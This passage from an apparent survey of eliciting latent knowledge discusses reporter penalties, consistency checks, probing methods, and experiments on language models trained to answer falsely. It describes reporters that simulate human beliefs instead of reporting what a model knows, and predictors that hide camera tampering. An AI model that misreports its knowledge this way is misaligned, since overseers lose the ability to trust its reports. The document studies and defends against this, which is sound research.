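A translator contains a lot of information about its predictor, so only a predictor much like the original will fit it. Its m(R) is therefore large, and the penalty gives it credit for that information. The following sizes are invented, for a predictor of size 1,000:

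| Reporter | Size | Smallest predictor it fits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 300 | 900 | 400 |
| Human simulator | 100 | 50 | 1,050 |
| Simulator that memorizes the predictor | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Simulator that checks the predictor's size | 105 | 1,000 | 105 |

The translator beats the ordinary simulator even though the translator is three times as large. The simulator in the third row contains a copy of the predictor and gives nonsensical answers when attached to any other, so it works with only one predictor, as the penalty requires. But here the copy makes the simulator too large.

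Christiano and colleagues point out that the copy can be small if the predictor has a short description. A model of physics might apply the same few laws to a huge number of atoms, which would make it easy to describe but hard to translate. If the predictor's size is 50 instead of 1,000, the simulator that memorizes it has size 150 and a penalty of 150, which is lower than the translator's penalty, since that can't fall below the translator's own size of 300. But the predictor also has to describe how the world starts out, including the people in it, and that may take much more than 50.

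The last row shows a more compact trick, which a later proposal identified. The reporter checks only the predictor's total size and gives nonsense answers if it is less than 1,000. This check adds almost nothing to the reporter's size, but it guarantees that no predictor smaller than 1,000 works with the reporter. The simulator then beats the translator even when the predictor has no short description.

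The same proposal, called the circuit distillation prior, replaces |P| − m(R) with the amount of information needed to identify the predictor once we know it fits the reporter. Knowing that a predictor is 1,000 bits long still leaves up to 2^1000 candidates, so the reporter in the last row gets almost no credit for its check. Memorizing part of the predictor doesn't help either, because each copied bit lengthens the reporter by about as much as it saves. A simulator could still get credit for a short test that only the right predictor would pass, but such a test would be hard to find.

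This repair favors the translator over the simulator by roughly the size of the predictor, not counting the part that models people. For the small physics model, that advantage is at most 50, which doesn't make up for the translator being 200 larger than the simulator. So the circuit distillation prior improves on a plain size penalty but doesn't solve the worst case.

### Checking answers against each other

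A simulator's answers may each look reasonable but together form a suspicious pattern. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. Some of the vault's plans repeatedly access one memory location, which can corrupt nearby locations and help to tamper with the camera. The predictor models this effect and assigns such plans a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance of stopping the robber, so the diamond looks safe about 50% of the time. People don't understand the effect and give tampering only a 1% chance.

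The translator reports the predictor's probabilities, a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the diamond is safe, with the two events independent. The simulator uses only the predictor's 50% chance that the diamond will look safe. A person seeing a safe-looking diamond would think tampering and a successful defense equally likely, so the simulator reports a 25% chance of each. It also reports well under a 1% chance of both, because either one is enough to explain the footage. If the two events were independent, the chance of both would be about 6%. Training could penalize this negative correlation.

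Such checks may also make dishonesty take more computation, because a reporter without access to the other cases in a check has to give answers that would be consistent across all the cases it might include. Christiano and colleagues compare this to questioning two witnesses separately in the theory of interactive proofs. Witnesses who can't communicate have to give answers that agree, which is much harder than working out the most convincing answer to each question, as a single witness could, unless the answers are true.

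A reporter can still cheat by simulating a person and then adjusting its answers to remove the suspicious correlations. This requires determining which way the human model is wrong, for example whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance that the diamond will look safe. Running the predictor many times could settle this but would take too long, so the reporter could instead use an intermediate model only slightly better than the human one. If the human model has size N, the intermediate model might have size 2N and the predictor 10^12 N. Running the intermediate model a million times, at 2N steps per run, takes 2 × 10^6 N steps. A translator that reads just 1% of the predictor takes 10^10 N steps, 5,000 times as many.

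A commenter doubted that such a small model would be good enough, because it might capture the memory trick but not a more advanced attack that the predictor captures. On plans that use that attack, the cheating reporter would fail the check and the translator would pass, so a suitable weight on consistency should favor the translator. The reply was that the intermediate model only has to correct the correlations that people would find suspicious. The largest of these come from the biggest gaps between the human and AI probabilities, and a slightly better model would probably detect most of those gaps too.

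Neither side could show how many of the gaps the intermediate model would miss. Weighting consistency very heavily isn't a safe solution, because the human model has systematic errors. The translator will violate some human expectations by telling the truth, and a cheating reporter can look more consistent by adjusting its answers to match those expectations. A check on which the translator always scored best would be exciting, according to the reply, but nobody in the exchange had one.

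### Penalties that ignore the predictor

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, argued that a proposal that doesn't depend on the predictor can't find the translator in the worst case. Such a proposal trains on human labels to rule out reporters that contradict them, then uses a penalty or some other preference to choose among the rest. Suppose two predictors forecast the same footage, but only one knows that a robber has replaced the diamond with a picture on a screen. A reporter that answers "the diamond is there" misreports what that predictor knows but translates the other honestly. If the training method applies the same preference whatever the predictor knows, it could produce a translator for one predictor and a human simulator for the other.

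A commenter didn't follow this step. They expected a translator trained for one predictor to give incoherent answers when attached to a different predictor, rather than simulate a human. This seems right for most pairs of predictors, since a dictionary for one is useless for another.

But Gao's conclusion doesn't depend on the translator turning into a simulator. The labels rule out a translator that gives incoherent answers, while the human simulator fits the labels for every predictor that produces readable footage. The simulator's size penalty is the same for every predictor, so the penalty selects the translator only when the translator is smaller than the simulator. If the simulator were 20 bits long, only about a million programs would be shorter. With two million predictors that each needed a different translator, the penalty would select the simulator for about half of them or more.

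A real simulator would be millions or billions of bits long, so there would be an astronomical number of smaller programs. The counting argument then shows that a size penalty must fail for some predictors, but not that it fails for the ones people are likely to train. The argument applies less directly to the penalty for using late-computed values, which depends on the order of the predictor's computation, and to the reward for fitting few predictors, which depends on the predictor's contents. Those two need their own counterexamples, such as the robber who tampers first.

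### What speed penalties might still achieve

Christiano and colleagues found counterexamples to both size and speed penalties, but they were more hopeful about speed penalties because someone might find a set of training questions on which translation saves enough time. They were most optimistic about combining a speed penalty with the penalty for late-computed values and with consistency checks. Christiano himself put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

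They also had a less demanding goal than making honesty the policy with the lowest total loss. The reporter that minimizes the loss might combine an internal translator with shortcuts, as in the example of the robber who tampers first. It would translate when that was the fastest way to answer and stop early when it could predict what people would believe. The developers might then be able to extract the translator and discard the shortcuts. Christiano and colleagues considered it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to work this way.

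To extract the translator, they suggest having people, with AI help, try to score as well as possible on the penalized task while training searches for information that helps them. If a translation helps, the search should find one, and people could then use it to give honest answers instead of high-scoring ones. The information must be in a form people can use, which may take more resources than building it directly into a network.

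If a powerful system arrived before anyone had solved the problem, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and reject a plan if any reporter reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails later is probably giving the answer a human would give. An alarming answer that no human would have given therefore deserves attention, even if most reporters disagree with it. This approach needs only one of the penalties to work, as long as nobody trains the reporters to be alarming or to disagree for its own sake.

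The approach could also reject many harmless plans. If each of 20 reporters independently raised a false alarm on 1% of harmless plans, the owner would reject about 18% of them. The reporters' failures may also not be independent. If a predictor is so large that a translator must be much larger and slower than a simulator, penalties on size and on run time could both select the simulator, and training more reporters with the same two penalties would not help.

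Christiano and colleagues were most interested in asking why a reporter's answers are consistent. For example, people expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to be there after 11. A translator might satisfy this expectation because the predictor has one unit for each of these two facts and a strong connection between the two units. A simulator satisfies it because it searches for stories that people would find consistent. Training could then prefer the reporter whose consistency has the simpler explanation, even if that reporter is larger or slower. But Christiano and colleagues could not define what counts as an explanation.

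The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* develops this idea in a setting with two sensors, A and B. Scientists notice a surprisingly frequent pattern in the readings and suppose that an object they call a "glider" causes it, without knowing that a glider is an arrangement of five live cells. They train a model that reproduces the pattern and expect something inside it to correspond to gliders. They look for it by trying to explain why the model produces the pattern so often, which doesn't require them to label any gliders.

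## How can a probe that reads knowledge be told from one that learns the task?

Language researchers were training small reporters, which they call probes, well before anyone described the SmartVault. They train a probe on a network's activations to predict a single property, such as whether a word is a noun. Because people can check these answers, researchers can measure how much of a correct answer comes from the probe itself, which the vault's owner cannot do.

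To train a probe, a researcher freezes the network's weights, runs the network on sentences with known labels, and records the activations for each word. The researcher then trains the probe, which is a classifier, to predict the labels from the activations, and tests it on new sentences. The simplest probe is linear. It computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and picks the label with the highest sum. A larger probe first passes the activations through one or more layers of its own units.

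Suppose a probe labels 97% of words with the right part of speech. The network may have used the sentence to determine that "love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "we love pizza". Or the activations may only identify each word, and the probe may have learned a dictionary in which "pizza" is a noun and "of" is a preposition. Its correct answers would then be probe artifacts, meaning that they come from what the decoder learned or computed and not from what the model represents. A dictionary would do well because most words have one usual part of speech. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) estimates that knowing an English word without its sentence removes 82% of the uncertainty about its part of speech.

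### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can learn such a dictionary. They gave each distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech labels at random, and the word kept its label in every sentence. "Pizza" might always count as an adverb. The network can't have learned these labels, because the researchers invented them. A probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and they define

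selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They trained probes on about 40,000 sentences, using activations from the first of two layers in which ELMo, an early language model, combines each word with its context:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
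| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels and 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones. Its extra capacity therefore helps it memorize words far more than it helps it find anything new in ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowers accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably make the larger probes more selective.

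The results are harder to interpret for a second task, in which the probe identifies the word that each word depends on grammatically. A probe with 1,000 hidden units got 92.3% right, compared with 89.0% for a simpler one, but it scored 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. Selectivity doesn't show whether the extra 3.3 points come from structure in ELMo that the simpler probe can't read, or from the larger probe learning more of the task for itself.

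The larger part-of-speech probe also often labeled "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", where the correct label was singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and combined them itself. The linear probe was less able to do this and made the mistake less often. If they are right, the larger probe inferred a wrong label that ELMo had not inferred.

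Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was slightly less accurate (96.6%) than one on the first, but more selective (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are harder to identify from the second layer, so the probe has to rely more on information the network computed from context. When they replaced ELMo's upper layers with untrained ones, selectivity fell to 20.6 but accuracy was still 96.3%, so accuracy alone would barely distinguish the trained second layer from an untrained one.

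The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes further than these results allow when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Selectivity measures how well a probe could memorize arbitrary labels, and a probe with little capacity for that may still have memorized some of the real ones. In 2020 Pimentel and colleagues objected that choosing probes by selectivity favors ones that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the probe is the only possible explanation for success on random labels. Its own method scored 74.48% on a control task, just 19.8 points below its score on the real one. That small gap made the method look unselective, but another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite.

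A control task also tests only for the shortcut its designers had in mind. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which of a language model's internal states will lead to a correct answer when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the model's written reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position, but testing for other shortcuts would require other controls.

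### Charging the probe for what it learns

Another approach is to count what the probe learns as part of its cost. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice and Bob both have a network's activations but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can send him a trained probe, followed by whatever he needs to correct its predictions. If p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label yᵢ after seeing activations xᵢ, the total length is

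bits to describe the probe − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

For example, 10,000 evenly balanced yes-or-no labels take 10,000 bits to encode without a probe. If a small probe takes 500 bits to describe and leaves 0.1 bits of uncertainty per label, the total is 500 + 1,000 = 1,500 bits. If a large probe leaves the same uncertainty but takes 6,000 bits to describe, the total is 7,000 bits. The two predict equally well, but the large probe itself supplies much more of the relation between activations and labels.

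Voita and Titov measure this length in two ways. One describes the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights that need less precision. In the other, Alice sends only labels. She sends a small first batch uncompressed, she and Bob train identical probes on it, and she uses her probe to compress the next batch. They then retrain on everything sent so far and repeat. This code is short if the probe can learn the pattern from a few examples, so its length reflects how much data the probe needs.

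On ELMo's first contextual layer, the first method needed 85 kilobits for the real part-of-speech labels and 470 for random ones, while the second needed 96 and 515. On the layer below, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), yet the random labels took 267 kilobits and the real ones 163. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random labels in eight, but the description length was always shorter for the real ones.

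The first method also removes units that the probe doesn't need, so researchers don't have to choose the probe's size in advance. On ELMo's first contextual layer, a probe that started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each kept 55 and 35 units for the real labels, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

A short description still doesn't prove that training put the information there. In another part-of-speech test, the word layer needed 483 kilobits, untrained contextual layers 273, and the trained first layer 209. The untrained layers provided more than three quarters of the saving because they mix in information about neighboring words. Only the remaining 64 kilobits can be credited to training the contextual layers.

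Description length covers a probe's size and, in the second method, part of its search cost. It doesn't cover run time. This makes little difference for ordinary probes, where each weight is used about once per answer, but a short program that tries every key to a cipher would get a very short description. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that closes this gap. They consider only programs P that run within a time limit T, and find the one that minimizes

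|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to describe the data X with its help. The length of the best program is the data's "epiplexity", the structure that an observer with this much time can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which is what still looks random to that observer.

A generator can stretch a random 256-bit seed into a million bits. By Shannon's measure, the output contains at most 256 bits of information. But to an observer who can't break the generator, it looks like nearly a million bits of noise, with almost no structure to learn. The thieves' encrypted message would look much the same to a reporter with a realistic time limit.

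Finzi and colleagues designed the measure for choosing training data, but they also define a conditional version in which the program predicts labels Y from data X. This version could apply to a probe, with the activations as X. The program's running time would have a separate limit, as cost parity requires. Program length and remaining uncertainty can be added without an arbitrary exchange rate because both are measured in bits.

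### How large should a probe be?

Researchers disagree about whether to restrict probes at all. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio made an early argument for linear probes, which was that a network's final layer is usually linear, so the earlier layers have to arrange information in a form that a linear layer can read. This argument is less convincing for information that the network uses before the final layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates whether information is present from whether a linear probe can decode it, and describes a non-linear probe that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than linear ones in several languages. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) tries to explain the success of linear probes by constraints in the networks' architecture. If such an explanation holds for a layer, a linear probe is a reasonable choice there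 because the rest of the network also reads that layer linearly.

In 2020 Pimentel and colleagues took the opposite view. If the aim is to estimate how much information activations R hold about a property T, any probe gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and H_q(T | R) is the probe's average loss. A more accurate probability estimate lowers the loss and tightens the bound, so one should use the best-performing probe, whatever its size. On this view, learning the task is no different from finding the information in the activations.

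Activations can't hold more information than the sentence they were computed from, by the data processing inequality. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would therefore reveal facts about language and nothing about the network. So they ask researchers to define how easy information is to extract, but they don't offer a definition themselves.

Their measurements show why ease of extraction matters. They compared BERT, a language model, with fastText word vectors, which ignore the surrounding sentence. BERT's activations improved part-of-speech predictions in only five of eleven languages. When the probe had to label grammatical relations between words, BERT's advantage was at most 12% of the initial uncertainty. In Turkish, the estimated advantage for parts of speech was −0.13 bits. The true figure can't be negative, because BERT's activations also identify the word. The estimate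 was negative because the probe, trained on about 38,000 words, hadn't learned to extract everything from the activations.

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) argue that a probe used to measure how much information a component could extract from its input should have the same architecture as that component. The probe is therefore linear if the component is linear, and can do more complicated calculations only if the component can.

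They tested this on attention heads, the components through which a transformer combines information from different words. For words i and j with activations rᵢ and rⱼ, a head computes the score

αᵢⱼ = (Krᵢ)ᵀ(Qrⱼ),

where K and Q are tables of learned weights. It then converts the scores for each word i into positive weights that sum to one. The probe does the same calculation with its own K and Q, and treats each weight as the strength of a possible grammatical link. To get the probability of a sentence's whole tree of links, it multiplies the weights of the links in that tree and divides by the sum of the same products for all possible trees. If there were only two possible trees, with products of 0.3 and 0.1, the first would have a probability of 0.3/0.4, or 75%.

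The English test sentences contained an estimated 31.2 bits of information about their trees on average. The probe extracted up to 28.0 of those bits (90%) from BERT, and up to 27.7 and 25.5 from the related models ALBERT and RoBERTa. It did much worse on an untrained network, so training had made the trees easier to extract. A more restricted probe, in which K and Q had to be identical, extracted only about 23 bits, so using it would have underestimated what an attention head could extract.

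Of these proposals, the bottleneck principle comes closest to limiting the probe to the model's own resources. The network's architecture sets the limit, and the probe has the same number of weights as the component's scoring calculation. Its run time is also similar, apart from the sum over trees, which an attention head doesn't compute. But the limit is based on one component rather than the whole model. This largely avoids the recomputation objection, since a single attention head can't repeat the work of all the layers below it, but the probe may miss a fact that the network can extract only by using several components in sequence.

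The probe can also have weights that no component in the network has. The strong and weak chess programs likewise had equal resources but used them differently. When Pimentel and colleagues used the weights that BERT's own heads compute, none of the heads produced anything close to a grammatical tree. Each head might use part of the tree, or the heads might not use the trees at all. The probe measures what a head could use if training had given it suitable weights, which is an upper limit on what the head does use.

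### Usable information

All these proposals measure information relative to some set of decoders. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the choice explicit. Let V be the family of decoders that an observer may use, such as all linear probes or all networks below a certain size. A decoder f sees X and gives a probability to each possible answer Y. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average loss that any decoder in the family can achieve:

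H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log₂ f[X](Y)], over all f in V.

The usable information, also called V-information, is how much X reduces that loss:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

The symbol ∅ means the decoder sees nothing and can only learn how common each answer is. Xu and colleagues also require that every decoder be able to ignore X. Seeing X then can't make the best prediction worse, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, the definition gives Shannon's mutual information.

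With a smaller family of decoders, computation can increase usable information. Suppose two switches control the lock on the vault, and the door is unlocked when exactly one of them is up. Each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. A linear decoder given the two positions can do no better than guess, because neither position alone makes an unlocked door any more likely. The switches therefore give it 0 bits of usable information about the door. If a layer of the predictor combines the positions into a single value that is 1 when they differ, a linear decoder can read the answer from that value and gets the full 1 bit. The Shannon information about the door is 1 bit both before and after the layer.

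Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has almost no usable information about its topic for a family of decoders that can read English but can't break the cipher, and decrypting it creates some. They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says that nothing is violated, because the processing makes existing information more usable and adds none. The disagreement is only about what to call information.

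For a vault, the useful question is how much the activations add to what a decoder could get from the input. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extend the definition to answer it. Write B for the baseline, here the input, and A for the activations. The conditional usable information is

I_V(A → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, A).

The decoder in the second term receives both the baseline and the activations. If it received only the activations, a layer could get a negative score for discarding information that was obvious from the input, even if the layer contained a conclusion that the input did not.

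Hewitt and colleagues measured how much information about part of speech ELMo's two contextual layers held beyond the word layer. Subtracting the baseline's score from each layer's score gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. The conditional method gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss in the second layer was information that a decoder could get from the word layer.

Suppose the question is whether the robber is holding the diamond, which is true on half of the nights in a test. A decoder that knows nothing else has 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose the best decoder in the family is right 80% of the time from the input alone and 90% of the time when it also sees the activations. Suppose too that both are calibrated, so that they give their answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 on every night. For a decoder that is right with probability p, the remaining uncertainty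 is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

For 80% this is 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.722 bits, and for 90% it is 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits. The activations add

0.722 − 0.469 = 0.253 bits.

The same 10-point gain would amount to only 0.029 bits if accuracy rose from 50% to 60%. Calibration also matters. A decoder that is right 90% of the time but always claims to be 99.9% sure has an average loss of about 0.998 bits, barely less than the 1 bit from guessing by coin toss. Its average is that high because each mistake adds a loss of almost 10 bits.

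The choice of family can change the answer completely. In the following invented example, the predictor has worked out where the diamond is, and only the decoder family varies:

| Decoder family | Accuracy from input alone | Accuracy with activations too | Bits the activations add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak to read the fact | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Linear probes | 55% | 90% | 0.524 |
| Medium-sized networks | 80% | 90% | 0.253 |
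| Networks as large as the predictor | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The value of the activations to a decoder rises and then falls as the decoders grow. When decoders can use as much compute as the predictor, the best one can work out the fact from the input, so the activations add nothing, even though the predictor still knows the fact. Measuring a range of decoder families is therefore more informative than picking one. The activations should have positive value over a wide range of decoder sizes if the predictor needed a lot of computation to reach the fact, but they will add almost nothing at any size if the fact is obvious from the input.

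Usable information is also defined by the best decoder in the family, however hard that decoder is to find. A researcher has only the decoder that training found. If training falls further short of the best decoder with the activations than without them, the measured gain will be too small. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that description length can complement usable information here, since it reflects how much data a probe needs. The researcher still has to choose a family, by deciding which probes Alice may send.

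### Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A feature can be easy to decode and have no effect on anything the network does. To test for use, researchers change the feature inside the network and see whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this by removing information. If a linear probe reads a property along a direction w in the activations h, one can delete that direction:

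h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w.

With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Every input now has the same value along the probe's direction, so the probe can no longer tell inputs apart. Other directions may carry the same property, so the researcher trains a new probe on what remains and repeats this until linear probes fail. The network then continues its calculation from the altered activations.

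Deleting directions can hurt a network's performance whatever they contain, so a drop in performance alone doesn't show that the network used the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists the checks the method requires. The network must contain the property and must perform worse without it. The drop must be larger than the one caused by removing the same amount of random information, and adding the property back should restore most of the performance. The paper also tests two other ways of erasing a property, which should remove less unrelated information.

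Tests of this kind have found large differences between what a probe reads and what a model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe that uses the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to detect whether statements are true. They split the activations into many features with a tool called a sparse autoencoder, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how much they mattered to the model. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that the probe and the model shared changed the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The features that mattered only to the probe mostly affected the probe's answers.

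Equally accurate probes can also mean different things in different models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports near-perfect probes at every layer of two models that handle both images and text. Altering Chameleon-7B's activations along a single direction had an effect of 33.2 percentage points. The same kind of change in BAGEL had no effect distinguishable from chance, and altering 16 directions at once had no selective effect either. Better probes could not have revealed this difference, because both sets were already almost perfect.

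An intervention can give the vault's owner evidence that a decoder's accuracy can't. Suppose a probe reads "someone has tampered with the camera" from the predictor's trace. If changing that value to "no tampering" makes the predictor forecast an empty pedestal, the predictor was using the fact. If a strong decoder had instead worked out the tampering for itself, there would usually be no such value to change. The map from activations to features also has to be limited, because Sutter and colleagues' swaps succeeded even in language models with random weights once the map was powerful enough.

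A failed intervention is weaker evidence, because the predictor may hold a second copy of the fact in a form that linear probes can't detect, and keep using it after the first is erased. Or the predictor may represent the fact without using it in its predictions. For example, once a fixed image covers the camera, the diamond's location no longer affects what the camera shows.

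## What have tests with small and large reporters on language models shown?

A reporter's correct answers are good evidence about a model only if researchers have some other way to find out what the model knows. They can arrange this by training a language model to give false answers to questions it answers correctly in other circumstances, or by teaching it facts it could not have learned elsewhere. They can then check whether a reporter recovers the truth from the model's activations.

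### Probes on models trained to err

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to answer truthfully when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". In one task, the model judges whether a sum is correct. It accepts 31 + 25 = 56 for Alice, but for Bob it accepts a sum only if the first digit of the answer is one too high, so it rejects 56 and accepts 66. Training eight base models, of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve tasks produced 96 "quirky" models.

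The training for Alice shows how well each model can do the task, but not whether it still represents the truth while it answers falsely for Bob. The reporters were linear probes that read a single layer, so each had only thousands of weights. Mallen and colleagues trained them on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. The correct answer and the model's output are the same for Alice, so a probe could learn to read either one. This resembles the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator, except that the dishonest probe predicts what the model will output instead of what a human would believe.

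They scored each probe by the probability that it rates a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. They then calculated how much of the gap between two reference probes it closed:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's false answers, and the ceiling is the score of one trained on correct answers for Alice. In the hardest test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probing method scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap, and the other six recovered between 54% and 72%. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the best method recovered 89%.

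Probes on middle layers usually kept tracking the truth when the name changed to Bob, but some probes on later layers switched to predicting the model's false output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well on its training task as a probe on the best layer. A probe on a late layer is as small and fast as one on a middle layer, so a limit on size or run time would not have excluded the probes that switched.

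The last layer also contained the truth. A probe trained there on correct answers for Bob scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice. So an honest probe of the same size existed, but training on Alice's answers didn't reliably find it.

Two of the tasks show that a model can represent a fact it doesn't need for its answer. Bob's answers about addition depend on the true sum, so the model presumably has to work it out. But in a task about whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, Bob's answer depends only on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". The name comes first in that prompt, so the model could have skipped the logic from the start. Yet the best method recovered 86% of the gap on this task, compared with 81% on addition. A definition by extraction would count the logical relation between the sentences as something the model knows,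 though a definition by use might not.

Probes did less well elsewhere. The best method recovered only 40% of the gap on science questions, and in two tasks the models had hardly learned Bob's errors, so there was almost no gap to recover. Mallen and colleagues also tried a simple version of the consistency checks that Christiano and colleagues proposed. This method needs few labels and looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one. It rarely switched to predicting the model's output, but it recovered only 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions and 15% when trained on all the questions.

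Knowledge may be easier to extract from these models than from a model that learned to mislead people on its own. Most of the experiments changed the base model only slightly, through a small set of added weights. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights instead, the best method's share fell from 76% to 69% on the models they compared. The training also didn't reward models for making the truth hard to find.

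### Answers a model can rank but not produce

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for hidden knowledge that nobody had deliberately trained a model to conceal. They measure knowledge of a fact by ranking. Take every pair of one right answer and one plausible wrong answer, and count how often the right one gets the higher score:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

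An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can also use the model's activations. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score.

Their example is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine, which makes the question harder than it looks. Gemma, a model with 9 billion parameters, gave these scores:

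| Answer | Right? | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" when asked to check it | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of producing them orders three pairs correctly, so K is 3/8. Asking the model to check each answer gives 5/8, and the probe orders all eight pairs correctly. But the probe's perfect score depends on "Volvo" scoring slightly higher than "BMW Group", and none of its scores reaches 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.5 would classify all six answers as wrong. Whether Gemma "knows" who makes the bus therefore depends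 on whether the probe's scores are used to compare answers or to judge each one separately.

The full study used roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model grade them, and added the right answer if it was missing. They trained the probe on other questions. The probe ranked answers better than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of fact, by a relative average of 40%. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

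The probe probably didn't supply these answers itself, because a linear probe can't compute who married whom and this one could not have memorized the test facts. We can be less sure that the knowledge was hidden from every external score, because Gekhman and colleagues tested only three. Asking the model to check an answer was always the best of the three, and it worked so well with Llama that it accounts for much of that model's small gap. A better way of asking might narrow the other gaps too.

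For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Luck could explain some of these cases, because if the model kept producing the same wrong answer, a random ranking would put the right answer above it half the time. But choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest also raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, and adding the right answer to the samples whenever it was missing would have raised it to 32.0%.

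The last figure also shows the probe's main limitation. It can pick out a correct answer from a set of candidates but can't generate one. Someone has to supply the candidates, and the model has to process each one before the probe can score it. The probe itself uses almost no computation, but ranking 1,000 candidates takes 1,000 runs of the model. If those runs count toward the reporter's computation, the procedure uses far more than the definition allows. This matters less for the vault, because there are only two candidate answers to whether the diamond is there.

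### Language models that read activations

A much larger reporter can answer open-ended questions in ordinary language. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (*LatentQA*, 2024) developed Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), the method that Li and colleagues later tested. They put an instruction, such as "Talk like a pirate", before a piece of text and had another language model write questions and answers about the instruction. They then ran the target model on the whole prompt, inserted its activations into a decoder that started as a copy of the target, and trained the decoder to answer the questions correctly.

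Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders of this kind on a wider range of tasks. An example goes through four steps:

1. The target model processes a text, and the researchers record its activations at some positions in one layer.
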